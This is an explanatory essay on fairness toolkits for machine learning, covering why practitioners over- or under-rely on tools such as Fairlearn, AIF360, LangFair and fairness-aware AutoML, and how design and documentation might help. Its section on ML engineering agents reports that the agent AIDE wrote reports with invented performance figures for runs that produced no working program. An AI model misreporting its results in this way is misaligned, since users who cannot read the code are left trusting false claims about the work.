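Interpretability tools and fairness toolkits both summarise a model in charts and numbers, both are free and widely used, and some products combine them. The What-If Tool has a tab for performance and fairness, and Microsoft's Responsible AI Toolbox contains both the Explanation Dashboard and the fairness dashboard that used to be part of Fairlearn. People who took SHAP's charts at face value would probably treat fairness charts the same way.

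SHAP shows how much each input contributes to a prediction, while a fairness metric shows how the results differ between groups. In the earlier example of a model that used applicants' districts, SHAP would attribute nothing to the applicant's group, because group was not an input, yet the selection rates differed by 0.32. One participant in the 2020 survey seems to have confused the two measures. After looking at a chart of the most important inputs, they wrote that the model did not seem "very much impacted by ethnicity or gender bias", which an importance chart can't establish.

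Fairness metrics are also easier to understand than SHAP and GAM scores. Most practitioners could probably explain a selection rate of 40%, so the finding that only 2% to 6% understood those scores doesn't carry over to fairness toolkits. It is harder to know what follows from the number, and here fairness toolkits may be more misleading than interpretability tools. Anyone who looked closely at the chart could see the fault at age 38. But when labels are wrong, as in the hospital example, an equalized odds difference of 0 looks the same as it would with perfect labels.

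No published experiment seems to have compared practitioners with and without a fairness toolkit and counted how many drew conclusions that the results did not support. The 17-point loss of accuracy is therefore not an estimate of the effect of Fairlearn or AIF360. The Fairkit-learn experiment instead compared the models that students built. *FairSight* (2019) compared a fairness interface with the What-If Tool and scored whether 20 participants, mostly graduate students, could point out the relevant information.

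No such experiment exists, but one could be run. In *Biased Programmers?*, Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020) had about 400 engineers build models to predict people's maths performance, and randomly varied their training data, incentives and guidance. Some received a short, jargon-free paper on correcting for unrepresentative data. Those who understood it reduced the bias in their models, but most did not follow the advice, and their models were worse than those of engineers who received only a simple reminder about bias. The experiment tested written advice rather than a toolkit, but a similar design would work for Fairlearn.

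## Why useful toolkits go unused

A team that never opens a fairness toolkit may release a model with a gap between groups that a simple comparison would have revealed. This is under-reliance, and it needs different remedies from over-reliance. A clearer explanation of equalized odds only helps people who are already looking at that metric, not those who have never heard of Fairlearn, have no data on sex or race, or have no time to run the check.

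### Tools that did not fit the work

Early research found many faults in the tools themselves. *Landscape and Gaps in Open Source Fairness Toolkits* (Lee and Singh, 2021) used a focus group, interviews and a survey to compare six toolkits with what practitioners needed. Thirunahari's class presentation on the study, *The Landscape and Gaps in Open Source Fairness Toolkits*, lists compatibility problems, poor integration with other tools, inadequate documentation and a demand for more complex algorithms. Someone who cares a lot about fairness could give up on a toolkit for any of these reasons.

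*Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems* (Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) had already found a more basic mismatch when the toolkits were only starting to appear. The researchers, including Miro Dudík, whose software became Fairlearn, interviewed 35 practitioners from 25 product teams and surveyed 267. Academics were mostly inventing ways to correct a model trained on a fixed dataset, whereas many of the interviewees' teams thought the data was the most important place to intervene. Among survey respondents whose teams had tried to fix a fairness problem, the most common approach was collecting more training data (73%), which a toolkit can't do.

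Few respondents said their teams had tools for measuring fairness. Only about a quarter of the sample was asked, and of those, 23% said it was "very" or "extremely" accurate that their team had fairness metrics, while 20% said the same of automated tests. Confidence in their models does not explain this, since 80% of those whose teams had found no fairness problems suspected they might have missed some. But 36% of respondents said their team did not prioritise fairness at all.

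Holstein and colleagues recruited some interviewees from teams whose products had received bad press for unfairness. They thought their participants might be unusually motivated, so neglect may well have been more common elsewhere.

### More use, but not much more understanding

Practitioners seem to use fairness toolkits more than they did then. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies, covering research up to August 2025 on privacy, explainability and other topics as well as fairness. The team started with 45 papers they already knew, searched academic databases, and followed citations in both directions until they found nothing new. Two of them summarised each paper and grouped the findings into themes, which the whole team discussed. All nine had published qualifying studies,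 so they were partly reviewing their own work.

Few practitioners in studies from before 2022 knew the toolkits, but in studies since 2023, practitioners describe using them regularly, often to audit products, and adapting them to their own work. The reviewers cite five studies for this later finding, at least one of which interviewed fairness specialists. If researchers used to interview ordinary data scientists and now interview specialists, toolkit use would appear to rise even if nobody had changed what they did.

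There is better evidence that awareness has grown. One researcher interviewed 26 practitioners in 2020 and again in 2023, when they described a broad shift towards taking AI ethics seriously. Many companies have also created specialist jobs in responsible AI, which makes an increase in toolkit use more plausible.

Understanding of the toolkits has improved less. More than 120 of the 161 papers report that even people responsible for fairness work often lack the knowledge or training to do it well. Interview studies from 2021 to 2025 repeatedly found that some practitioners wanted to use fairness toolkits but did not understand how "disparate impact", the ratio of selection rates, differs from equal opportunity. If more people use toolkits without understanding them better, over-reliance will probably rise even as under-reliance falls.

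The research also identifies many obstacles but provides much less evidence about which ones matter. Of the 161 papers, 106 used interviews, 28 used surveys and 26 used workshops, with some overlap. Only two ran controlled experiments. More than 120 papers mention that companies give responsible AI a lower priority than other development work, but we can't tell from this how many more people would use a toolkit if their employer gave them an afternoon to try it.

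### Expectations and habit

*From Expectation to Habit*, the 2024 study, used statistics to try to separate the reasons practitioners adopt fairness toolkits. The researchers surveyed 181 people through Prolific, a website that recruits research participants, and gave priority to those who already knew the toolkits well. Software developers were the largest group, at 25%, while 15% were project managers and 14% were data specialists.

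The survey used UTAUT2, a standard model of technology acceptance. In this model, people's beliefs about a technology shape their intention to use it, and intention, habit and organisational support shape how often they use it. The numbers below are standardised. For example, people who scored one standard deviation higher on expected performance scored 0.47 standard deviations higher on intention, if the other factors were equal.

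| Factor | What it means | Link with intention | Link with use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected performance | The toolkit will help me do my job | 0.47* | |
| Habit | I use it automatically | 0.32* | 0.54* |
| Organisational support | I have the resources and help I need | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Expected effort | It is easy to use | 0.06 | |
| Social influence | People who matter to me think I should use it | 0.01 | |
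| Enjoyment | It is pleasant to use | −0.07 | |
| Intention | I plan to use it | | 0.16* |

An asterisk marks a statistically significant link. The 0.54 for habit is probably a misprint, since the paper's other figures for the same link imply about 0.45. Habit would be the strongest predictor of use with either value.

The surprising finding that effort and organisational support don't matter is weaker than it looks. The 95% interval for the link between support and use, calculated here from the published standard error, runs from about −0.01 to 0.20, so a modest effect is possible. The sample was also chosen for familiarity with toolkits, so it was unlikely to include the people a study of under-reliance most needs to reach, those who had given up because a toolkit was too hard or because their employer gave them no time.

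The habit result is partly circular. Someone who rarely uses a toolkit can't have a habit of using it, so habit and use would be correlated whatever caused them. Respondents reported both in the same survey, and nobody checked how often they actually used the software.

Deng and colleagues' 2026 review misreports this survey. It cites the survey as evidence that some developers now test for fairness out of habit, especially where their employer supports the toolkits, but the survey found no significant effect of employer support. Unsupportive employers may still be a serious obstacle, as many interview studies report, but this survey isn't evidence of it.

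Suppose people adopt a toolkit because of what they expect from it and keep using it out of habit. A maker who promises "a fair model" would then attract more users than one who promises a comparison of error rates. Some of those users would trust the results too much. Others would try a mitigation method, find that it barely helped, and abandon the whole library, including the metrics they could have learned from. Exaggerated promises can therefore cause over-reliance in some people and under-reliance in others. People would be safer expecting only a quick way to see differences between groups, which the toolkit can provide.

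Users would then keep running whatever they set up first, out of habit. This is good if the metric suits the problem, because someone should repeat the comparison whenever the model changes. If they copied the metric from a tutorial about a different problem, they repeat the mistake each time.

Public code offers some evidence that useful toolkits go unused. Cannavale, Voria and colleagues, in *Fairness Set and Forgotten*, searched GitHub in March 2025 and found 1,096 projects that imported one of seven fairness toolkits. Nearly half were academic exercises or code for reproducing research. Only 31 applied machine learning to a practical problem, and 20 were left after the researchers removed copies and projects that did not really use the toolkit. In those projects, 99 of the 106 toolkit calls measured fairness and only seven were meant to improve it. Developers usually added the metrics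 early and then left them alone.

But many of these projects were too short-lived to show much about habit. Half had histories of ten weeks or less. Nine started in the last four months of 2024 and stopped that December. Two of those nine have the same university course code in their names, so some of the developers may have added a fairness check because an assignment required one. The paper gives a median lifetime of about 620 days for the measurement code, but only one of the 20 projects has a history that long, so the figure probably combines dates from different projects. Most companies' code is private, and their practices could be quite different.

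### Justified non-use and neglect

Leaving a toolkit unused is reasonable if its result would not improve the decision, or if the team has no lawful and practical way to get the data it needs. It is neglect if the team could have run a relevant check and didn't bother. A manager who treats all non-use as neglect will push people to run meaningless checks, and they may reshape their models to suit the software.

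Missing group data is often a good reason not to use a toolkit. Holstein and colleagues report that school policies and privacy law typically prevent companies that make software for American schools from collecting individual pupils' race or sex. Without a sensitive attribute, Fairlearn has no groups to compare. One hiring company built a tool, the "SETHtimator", to guess people's sex and ethnicity from their names and internet addresses. The team found it "buggy" and decided not to use it. That decision was probably wise, because wrong guesses could hide a real gap between groups or create a false one.

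Other teams tried to use averages for whole schools or regions and soon gave up for lack of time. Even with more time, they might not have learned much. If only the gifted pupils at a school use a product, the school's overall demographics are a poor guide to those of the product's users.

Teams also have good reason not to use a toolkit when their task falls outside its intended scope. A web search team noticed that image results for "CEO" showed mostly white men, which is a problem of representation rather than of who gets a loan or a job. Teams working on chatbots had similar trouble finding a suitable metric. Teams can still assess fairness seriously without a toolkit. An image-captioning team used a carefully chosen set of test images to discover that its system often labelled female doctors as nurses, and replaced both words with "healthcare professional".

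Toolkits also go unused for more ordinary reasons. Mim and colleagues found that some fairness tools are much better maintained than others, and a company may reasonably refuse to depend on an abandoned one. Some teams can compare groups without a toolkit, since a selection rate is easy to calculate in a spreadsheet.

A bank is clearly neglecting fairness testing if it has a model that approves or rejects loans, knows its customers' ages, and never compares the results for older and younger applicants. The data exist and the comparison is within a toolkit's scope, so teaching staff about the limits of metrics would not solve the problem. Someone needs the time and a reason to make the comparison. The studies in the 2026 review suggest that customer requests and the prospect of regulation help persuade companies to do this work, though the evidence is mostly what practitioners told interviewers.

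A team that lacks group data because nobody thought to ask for it is harder to judge. The team can't run a check today, but it might have been able to if someone had planned for one a year earlier. A data scientist told Holstein and colleagues that there "isn't really a thought process" about which data to take in, and that the team used whatever was available. I would call this neglect, unless the law or the people concerned would have prevented the team from collecting the data.

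### What a team without a check would miss

In the earlier example of 200 job applicants, a team that looked only at overall results would see that the model is 78% accurate and selects 76% of qualified people. The team would miss that the model rejects 30% of the qualified applicants in group B and 20% of those in group A. If those rates held for 10,000 applicants from each group, the model would reject 400 more qualified people in group B than it would at group A's rate.

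Waiting for complaints is least likely to reveal unfairness in hiring and lending, the kinds of problem that Fairlearn and AIF360 suit best. One engineer told Holstein and colleagues that "you'll know if there's fairness issues if someone raises hell online". That can work for an image captioner, because anyone can see a bad caption and post it, but a rejected applicant sees only one decision and can't compare how often two groups are rejected.

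With only 200 applicants, the check would give the team a reason to collect more data, but it would not prove that the model is worse for group B.

### Could warnings put people off?

Some people who keep hearing critics of fairness toolkits say that metrics are narrow, labels are unreliable and mitigation can backfire may decide not to assess fairness at all. No study in the 2026 review seems to have tested whether this happens.

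It is reasonable to worry that lowering people's expectations of a toolkit will discourage them from using it. Holstein and colleagues' interviewees often said that fear of unexpected side effects deterred them from fixing fairness problems. Many of Balayn and colleagues' participants did nothing about a harm when they felt they didn't know enough. And if people plan to use a toolkit mainly because they expect it to perform well, they should be less keen when they expect less of it.

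However, a warning may have little effect on people who already use a toolkit. If the links in *From Expectation to Habit* were causal, a warning that lowered expected performance by one standard deviation would reduce use, through intention, by only about 0.07 standard deviations (0.465 × 0.161). Most people would keep using the toolkit out of habit. Newcomers have no such habit and could be much easier to discourage, but the survey was not designed to include them.

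Fairlearn's makers have been more consistent than AIF360's about the limits of their software, and people still use it. In the 20 projects that Cannavale and colleagues studied, Fairlearn accounted for 51 of the 106 toolkit calls and AIF360 for 40. This is only weak evidence that warnings don't deter users, because the toolkits differ in many other ways and a few projects could account for most of the calls.

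A misread check may sometimes be worse than no check, because a reassuring score may lead a team to stop looking for a problem it might otherwise have suspected. But without measurements, it is hard to convince others that a problem exists. A manager of a translation product said that a hundred examples of a severe problem would make it "much easier internally" to get colleagues to accept the problem and solve it.

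The content of a warning probably matters more than how many warnings there are. "Fairness can't be reduced to a number" is true, but a busy engineer could take it as permission to skip the number. A warning such as "This score assumes that your labels are right" gives the engineer something to check.

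## Language models and automated pipelines

Fairlearn and AIF360 suit models that sort people into categories, and they leave the choice of metric to the user. A chatbot usually doesn't sort people, and some newer software selects the metric automatically. In either case, people can easily believe that a tool has checked for unfairness when it hasn't.

### Selection rates for an assistant that writes letters

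Suppose an assistant built on a language model writes reference letters for 100 men and 100 women. To compute a selection rate, someone has to decide which letters count as "selected". The obvious choice is to count every letter, which gives both groups a rate of 100% and a demographic parity difference of 0, even if every woman's letter is terrible.

An analyst could instead count the letters that call the candidate a leader. If 60% of the men's letters do and 40% of the women's do, the difference is 0.2. But an analyst who counted praise for teamwork might find the same gap in the women's favour. Neither analyst can calculate the equal opportunity difference, because no record shows which candidates deserve to be called leaders. They may not know the candidates' genders either, since a request might give only a surname.

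Wan, Pu and colleagues (2023), in *Kelly is a Warm Person, Joseph is a Role Model*, compared the wording of reference letters that language models wrote for men and women. In one example, ChatGPT called a student named Kelly a "well-liked member" of the community and one named Joseph a "natural leader". The researchers counted words across many letters and compared them using odds ratios. For example, if "exceptional" made up 20 of every 1,000 adjectives in men's letters and 10 of every 1,000 in women's, its odds ratio would be about 2. They also compared how many sentences were formal, positive or "agentic" (presenting the person as assertive or as a leader). They found significant gender bias in letters from both ChatGPT and Alpaca, an early open model. Models have changed a lot since 2023, so these results are weak evidence about current ones.

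Someone still has to decide which differences matter. Wan and colleagues based that decision on earlier research, which found that agentic language generally makes a candidate seem more hirable. One of their tests is too easy to fail. They picked out sentences that the candidate's biography did not support, and concluded that the model had "propagated" bias if these sentences did not differ significantly from the whole letter. With few letters, hardly any difference is significant, so even an unbiased model could fail.

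Classic fairness metrics still work when a language model does a classic task, such as sorting applications into "interview" and "reject". Fairlearn can compare interview rates across groups, as long as the user knows each applicant's group.

Anthis, Lum and colleagues argue in *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (2024) that nobody can make a general-purpose model fair across all its uses, because each population and task has different requirements. Even equal representation can be the wrong goal. In February 2024, Google's Gemini produced images with a mix of races and genders for historical settings in which nearly all the soldiers and politicians had been men of European descent. Those images might have scored well on a simple count of the groups in them. Anthis and colleagues still think that testing a model for a particular use is feasible and worthwhile.

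### Tools that practitioners turn down

Stereotyped or demeaning portrayals are representational harms, which Fairlearn's makers leave largely outside its scope. Researchers have published many datasets, benchmarks and classifiers for measuring these harms in language models. For *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms*, Harvey, Sheng and colleagues (2025) interviewed 12 people whose jobs included this kind of measurement. The participants knew of a range of public tools, but no more than two of them used any one tool.

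Some tools did not measure what the participants needed. One participant examined a dataset for measuring gender bias in hate-speech detectors and found that many examples merely contained gender words. Another kept finding mislabelled rows in public benchmarks. Half the participants were uncomfortable with public benchmarks and datasets in general, because a model may have trained on the test questions. Scores could also be hard to interpret. One participant said that "you end up with a number" and then have to decide when it becomes a problem. Five of the 12 had found no public tool useful enough to use.

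Practical obstacles kept participants from using other tools that might have been useful. Some companies could not send customers' data to an outside tool or could not use a dataset because of its licence, and some participants had no time to search for tools. One organisation wanted a short list of test cases that must never fail, but it was unclear how to get "the 30 cases" from a large benchmark.

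Many participants wrote their own tests instead, often with private data. These tests may suit the product better, but outsiders can't check them. Some participants also gave low priority to measuring harms they had no clear way to fix, which makes it harder to learn how serious those harms are.

Unlike people who take a toolkit at face value, these practitioners asked whether a tool was valid before using it. They were less careful about reliability. Other researchers have shown that small changes in how someone runs a test can change the result, but none of these practitioners reported rejecting a tool because its scores were unstable. Harvey and colleagues suspect this is because most tools had already failed on other grounds.

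The sample is small and probably skewed towards people with complaints. The researchers emailed 73 practitioners they did not know and got one interview. Many of the researchers had faced some of the same problems in their own jobs. The interviews therefore show that these difficulties exist, but not how common they are. Deng and colleagues' 2026 review likewise found that toolkits and guidelines often don't fit particular applications.

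### What LangFair's scores cover

LangFair is a free library from the American company CVS Health. *LangFair* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2025) presents it as a complement to toolkits such as Fairlearn. Users supply a sample of their own prompts, and the software collects a model's answers and scores them. For toxicity and stereotypes, it reports the share of answers that a classifier flags. It can also swap words such as "he" and "she" in a prompt and compare the two answers. The answers "He led his team well" and "she led her team well" share three of their five words in order, which gives a similarity of 0.6. If the user first masks the gendered words, the similarity is 1.

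*Bring Your Own Prompts* (Bouchard, 2024), since revised to cover newer models, tested five models on five sets of prompts. GPT-4o's answers were toxic 18.1% of the time on prompts chosen to provoke toxicity, and almost never when it summarised conversations. The share of stereotyped answers was 2.9% for harmless prompts and 8.9% for summaries. Bouchard therefore warns that a benchmark score does not guarantee safety in another use. The models tested are now dated, but this warning probably applies to newer ones too.

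LangFair's three stereotype scores also disagree. The classifier flagged more answers from all five models on prompts that invite gender stereotypes than on harmless prompts. The other two scores, which measure how often stereotyped words appear alongside words for each group, were better on the stereotype prompts for all five models. Bouchard calls these two scores "relatively stable", but a user who looked only at them could draw the opposite conclusion from a user who looked only at the classifier score.

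The comparison of answers about men and women is also easy to misread. On open-ended prompts such as "The man should work as a...", the average similarity between the two answers was only 0.51 to 0.57. Bouchard concludes that the models respond to the two groups in systematically different ways. But such a prompt has many reasonable endings, and the paper doesn't report how similar two answers to the *same* prompt would be. Without that figure, we can't separate the effect of gender from random variation.

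Bouchard acknowledges other limits. Toxicity classifiers are more likely to wrongly flag text that mentions minority groups, which is the text users want to test. Word swaps work poorly for attributes such as age and disability. The scores cover single text answers, not long conversations. The library also does not define an acceptable score.

LangFair can also choose the metrics. Its AutoEval function searches the prompts for words that refer to a group and compares answers across groups only if it finds some. Bouchard considers prompts without such words much less risky. But a request for a letter about Kelly might contain no such word and still suggest that she is a woman. Anthis and colleagues point out that language models can readily infer people's gender, age and location from text those people wrote. A user who gets no gender comparison from AutoEval might conclude that gender makes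 no difference to the answers, which is the old mistake of trusting a model because nobody gave it the sensitive attribute.

### Choices that the data cannot settle

Automated machine learning (AutoML) software takes a dataset and a measure of success, tries many models and settings, and returns the best one. Fairness-aware versions add a fairness metric as a second goal or a limit. Hilde Weerts, who led the 2023 paper on Fairlearn, also led *Can Fairness be Automated?* (Weerts, Pfisterer and colleagues, 2023). That paper concludes that fairness cannot be automated, but that the software has a place in part of the work.

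Much of what matters for fairness is missing from the data. Arrest records don't show how much crime the police missed, or whether they watched some areas more closely than others. The right metric depends on such facts and on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Other choices come before any dataset exists, such as whether a town builds a model to catch benefit fraud or one to find people who are entitled to benefits but haven't applied.

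Software can also satisfy a metric in a way nobody wanted. An employer could reach demographic parity by interviewing the least qualified women, few of whom would get the job. Weerts and colleagues think such an extreme result is unlikely, but that subtler versions would be hard to detect.

A fixed limit can hide better options. Suppose one model has a gap of 0.051 and is wrong about 10% of applicants, while another has a gap of 0.049 and is wrong about 14%. With a limit of 0.05, the software returns the second model, and the user may never see the first. Weerts and colleagues think it is more useful to show users the whole range of trade-offs.

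Trying many models also makes it more likely that one will score well by chance. In the earlier hiring example, with 100 applicants in each group, a model with a true gap of 0.1 would show a gap smaller than 0.02 about 8% of the time. If the software tried 20 such models and their errors were independent, at least one would show a gap that small 82% of the time. Models tested on the same applicants tend to make similar errors, so the real figure would be lower, but the selected model still needs a test on new data.

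There is a good case for automating the technical work, because software can apply sound testing procedures that a hurried person might get wrong, leaving more time to choose the data and the metric. Weerts and colleagues cite experiments in which tuning the settings of ordinary models worked as well as special fairness algorithms, or better. But they worry that users will expect the software to have picked the right goal too. Research on automation bias makes this a reasonable prediction, but they did not test it on AutoML users.

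Newer AI systems weaken part of the argument. An assistant built on a language model can ask who wrote the labels or read about how a hospital records costs, which an ordinary AutoML system can't do. But people would still disagree about what is fair. Luo, Ghanta and colleagues (2026), in *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments*, asked 18 people without AI training to define fairness for a credit-rating model. Their criteria varied widely and covered both the model's results and the facts it should use. An assistant could explain such options to a bank, but someone at the bank should choose between them and take responsibility for the choice.

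### Few safeguards in tools for hiring

In the doctoral thesis *Designing for Ethical AI*, Narayanan (2025) examined eight AutoML tools, ran them on human-resources data and found that they mostly left it to users to catch bias. Few gave visible alerts or explanations, and very few had dashboards that compared groups on metrics such as equalized odds. Code-based tools often required users to write the comparison themselves or install another library.

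An HR manager could easily take "best model" to mean "fair model", even though the software never compared the groups. Weerts and colleagues want people to make the important decisions, but people can't decide what to do about a gap between groups if the software doesn't show it to them.

Narayanan simulated how a non-expert would use each tool and did not observe real users. The thesis's claim that many interfaces reinforce automation bias is therefore a judgement about their design, not a measurement of users' behaviour. Narayanan also notes that DataRobot and Dataiku, two of the products tested, are adding features such as bias detection, so the thesis's criticisms may soon be out of date.

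### Assistants and agents that run the analysis

*FairAgent* (Dai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that uses a language model to automate most of the process. The user uploads a dataset, and the system suggests the sensitive attributes, a fairness metric and a mitigation method, then trains models until the fairness gap is close to a chosen limit. Users can override each suggestion, but the system is presented as eliminating "the need for deep technical expertise", and people without expertise are the least likely to notice a bad suggestion.

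In tests on two public datasets, FairAgent usually got close to its target gap of 0.05 with good accuracy. But the gap alone isn't enough to judge a model. When the system used Gemini 2.0 to predict which law students would pass the bar exam, the gap in predicted passes was 0.0497, but accuracy was only 72.5%, compared with about 90% and a similar gap for each of the other four language models. Dai and colleagues also say their experiments demonstrate savings in time and expertise, but the experiments they report had no users and measured neither.

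In *Be Fair! Can Machine Learning Engineering Agents Adhere to Fairness Constraints?*, Richter, Stoyanovich and Schelter (2026) tested two agents that write and run machine-learning code. They posed as a dermatologist who wanted a model to recognise skin cancer and gave each agent four versions of the request, seven times each. The simplest did not mention fairness, the second added "Be fair towards skin tone", the third specified a metric, and the fourth also suggested methods.

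With the second request, none of the seven programs written by the agent AIDE measured fairness, tried to improve it or read the column for skin tone. Three of the seven measured fairness correctly when the request specified a metric. All seven tried to improve it when the request also suggested methods, but the results did not become fairer. For patients with the darkest skin, the models often performed close to chance, and giving their images more weight in training did not help. When told "Be fair", Amazon's MLZero adjusted the balance between malignant and benign cases, which has nothing to do with skin tone.

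AIDE also produced some reports with invented results. Because of a software bug, some runs ended without producing a working program, but the agent still wrote a summary with performance figures. A dermatologist who read only the report would have had no reason to doubt it. Richter and colleagues fixed the bug before their main tests.

This was an exploratory study of one medical task. The agents used models such as gpt-4.1 and o4-mini, which are far weaker than today's, so current agents may do much better. But a user who can't read the code will still find it hard to tell whether telling an agent to "be fair" led it to check for fairness.

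Asking a language model to make the predictions may not help either. *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (Li, 2026) compared established bias-mitigation methods with newer ones based on language models on tabular data, and found that the established methods gave fairer and more accurate results. The newer methods mostly learn from examples in the prompt, so they don't use all the training data. Earlier studies had favoured the newer methods largely because those studies used artificially balanced test data.

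None of these studies measured how much users rely on an AI assistant's fairness analysis. This may be easier to measure than reliance on Fairlearn, because an assistant gives advice that people can accept or reject. Researchers could apply Schemmer and colleagues' method to the choice of a metric and include some clearly wrong suggestions, such as a metric that needs true labels for a dataset that has none.

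## What better design and documentation can do

Researchers have suggested many ways to make fairness toolkits harder to misuse, from pop-up warnings to compulsory training. Most of these suggestions come from watching people make mistakes, but few researchers have tested whether the changes prevent those mistakes.

### Warnings at the point of use

Seven of the 11 practitioners whom Deng and colleagues watched tried to make a model fair by dropping sensitive attributes. The researchers suggest that toolkits could show a warning when a user is about to make a common mistake like this one. Fairlearn's maintainers already explain the problem in their FAQ, with ZIP codes as the example, but users will look it up only if they already doubt the idea.

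Fairlearn could not easily give this warning itself, because the data it receives doesn't show which columns the developer used to train the model. It could warn about a small group, because it can count the rows. But it cannot detect wrong labels, so a warning about them would have to appear for every user.

Harrison, Bryson and colleagues avoided part of this problem in *JupyterLab in Retrograde* (2024). Retrograde is an add-on for JupyterLab, a program in which many data scientists write their code. It analyses the code to track how data moves through it, so it can notify people when they use a sensitive attribute, a column that may stand in for one, or data with missing values. It also reports how a model's performance differs between groups.

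In an online experiment, 51 data scientists built models for loan decisions. Some got the notifications throughout, some only at the end, and some never. The notifications led people to deal with missing data, avoid sensitive attributes as inputs, reduce the differences between groups and be more sceptical of their models. This is probably the best evidence that warnings can change what people build, but there were only about 17 people per condition. It's also unclear that avoiding sensitive attributes is an improvement, since Deng and colleagues' participants made the mistake of doing that without any prompting.

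Fairlearn's maintainers have also considered warnings. In July 2021, they discussed printing educational text at relevant moments, according to the project's *Community Call Meeting Notes* (2022). That December, they discussed how to handle experimental methods such as adversarial debiasing. The advice in the notes was not to add a warning, "otherwise why is it in the library", and to put the caveats in the documentation instead. Putting caveats there makes sense for a method that might not work, but it helps less with a metric that works but that people misread. Many users never reach the caveats. One of Deng and colleagues' participants went directly to the "Quickstart" page.

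Balayn and colleagues also recommend pop-up warnings, but note that practitioners do not always seem to take Fairlearn's existing warnings into account. Those warnings are mostly in the documentation, so this is only weak evidence against pop-ups. Pop-ups also carry a risk, because false alarms are a common reason people stop using automation. Users will soon stop noticing a reminder about labels that appears on every run. They are more likely to notice a warning that appears only when a group has fewer than 50 people.

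Software could also warn people who make many comparisons. If a user tests 20 groups at the usual 5% threshold and there are no real gaps, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%, assuming the tests are independent. Fairlearn's maintainers discussed this risk and noted that groups such as "women" and "older women" overlap, so the tests are not independent and some standard corrections may not suit them.

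### Examples that people copy

Most of Deng and colleagues' participants copied code from tutorials or documentation, so a tutorial's code probably matters more than its text. The researchers suggest showing wrong uses beside right ones. In the earlier example of a model that used applicants' districts, the wrong version would leave out the group column and label the model fair. The next lines would show readers that this approach fails by comparing selection rates and printing a gap of 0.32.

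Nobody seems to have tested this with a fairness toolkit. A hurried user could copy the wrong version, so it should always include the lines that expose the error.

Fairlearn's maintainers have concentrated on making their examples more realistic. Weerts and colleagues write that they try to give each example notebook a believable setting and real harms to real people. This has been difficult. In October 2021, the maintainers had a case study from the consulting firm EY with an authentic task, but they couldn't get the real data and considered the substitute inappropriate. They planned to add a disclaimer in red and ask readers for something better. The following March, they discussed making hospital readmissions their main example, partly because predicting people's incomes from census data was so artificial.

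Since people copy code from tutorials, tutorials could put the safeguards in the code. If the standard example printed the size of each group and a confidence interval, everyone who copied it would get both without having to read the documentation. Fairlearn took a small step in this direction in version 0.7.0, which added a function for counting the people in each group.

Function names also matter. A participant in Deng and colleagues' study found Fairlearn's "CorrelationRemover" more intuitive than AIF360's "DisparateImpactRemover". The AIF360 name sounds like a cure for a legal problem. Fairlearn's maintainers decided to call their version of adversarial debiasing "adversarial mitigation", a more modest name. Balayn and colleagues recommend replacing loaded words such as "bias" with more specific ones, after some of their participants took "bias" to mean any statistical skew.

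### Guidance for a particular field

General documentation does little to stop people from applying one field's metric or threshold in another, as many did with the four-fifths rule. Guidance written for hiring, lending or medicine could explain which comparisons make sense in that field and whom to consult.

Leaving a bad threshold out of a toolkit doesn't stop people from using one. Watkins and colleagues reported that a data scientist who found no threshold in Fairlearn took one from AIF360. In February 2022, Fairlearn's maintainers noted that people expect a fairness toolkit to include the four-fifths rule. They decided that the documentation should explain why Fairlearn doesn't support such thresholds and perhaps what to do instead.

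Deng and colleagues suggest that documentation could refer to particular laws, which might prompt engineers to talk to their legal department. Many practitioners seem willing to do so. Of the 27 survey respondents who said which experts they would involve in a fairness problem, 21 chose legal and regulatory experts and 20 chose experts in the business domain.

The main drawback of such guides is the work of writing them and keeping them current. A guide to American hiring written in 2024 would already be badly out of date on federal enforcement, and an outdated guide could be worse than none, because people would trust it. Toolkit projects also have few people to spare. In early 2022, Fairlearn's maintainers did not have enough reviewers with expertise in machine learning and statistics, let alone in employment law or medicine.

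### Required questions and checklists

A toolkit could withhold a metric until the user answers questions such as who wrote the labels and which kind of mistake does more harm. This is aimed at people who apply every metric without asking what they mean. Balayn and colleagues suggest similar "attention checks". Their interviews offer some support, because participants began to think about their choice of metric once the interviewer asked about it.

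But a text box can't follow up on a vague answer as an interviewer can, so users could just enter "n/a". Required questions would also disrupt tests that teams run automatically every night. Making the questions optional and printing the answers next to the score might work better, because few people would want to send their manager a result marked "Source of labels: not stated".

Checklists cover a whole project, so they can address decisions made before anyone opens a toolkit, such as whether to build the model. For *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI* (2020), Madaio, Stark, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach developed a fairness checklist with 48 practitioners. They concluded that a checklist could turn improvised work into a regular process and strengthen the position of individual employees who push for fairness. For example,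 an engineer who wants a week to examine the labels could point to an item on the list. Madaio and colleagues also warned that people may misuse checklists that don't fit practitioners' needs. They did not measure whether teams that used the checklist built fairer systems.

Deng and colleagues point out that doctors, pilots and structural engineers use checklists. The comparison is encouraging but imperfect, because a pilot can see whether the flaps are in the right position, while a team can tick "considered possible harms" after little thought. Balayn and colleagues worry that new safeguards will themselves become boxes to tick.

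The 2026 review by Deng and colleagues reports concerns that documentation may turn into a compliance exercise. Some companies now include the quality of documentation in employees' performance targets, which gives people a reason to do it but could also reward them for just filling in forms. Studies in finance, human resources and healthcare found that organisations often formally required fairness testing but rarely gave employees the expertise to do it, so a longer checklist would not help them much.

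### Decision trees

In *FairCompass*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2023) tried to help people choose a fairness metric. They thought checklists could be tedious and overwhelming, so they used a decision tree developed by other researchers instead. Each question in the tree leads to another question or to a metric, and the software then charts that metric for the groups the user has selected.

To evaluate the system, Liu and colleagues described how an imaginary practitioner would use it to check a lender's model for predicting incomes. She indicates in the tree that no policy requires affirmative action, that the groups should have equal base rates but don't, and that factors such as occupation legitimately affect income. Her answers lead to conditional statistical parity, which compares men and women with the same occupation or working hours. Among executives and managers, the rate at which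 the model predicts a high income is 34 percentage points higher for men than for women. After a similar check on working hours, she concludes that the model is unfair and that the lender should not use it.

This walkthrough contains a mistake that a real user could easily make. A base rate is the share of a group that has the outcome, such as the share of women who earn over $50,000. But the practitioner bases her answer on the fact that two-thirds of the people in the data are men, which is a difference in group size. In a dataset with 200 men and 100 women, the base rates would be equal if half of each group had high incomes. She may still have reached a sensible metric, but the tree could not detect that she had misunderstood a question, so she came away with more confidence than her reasoning justified.

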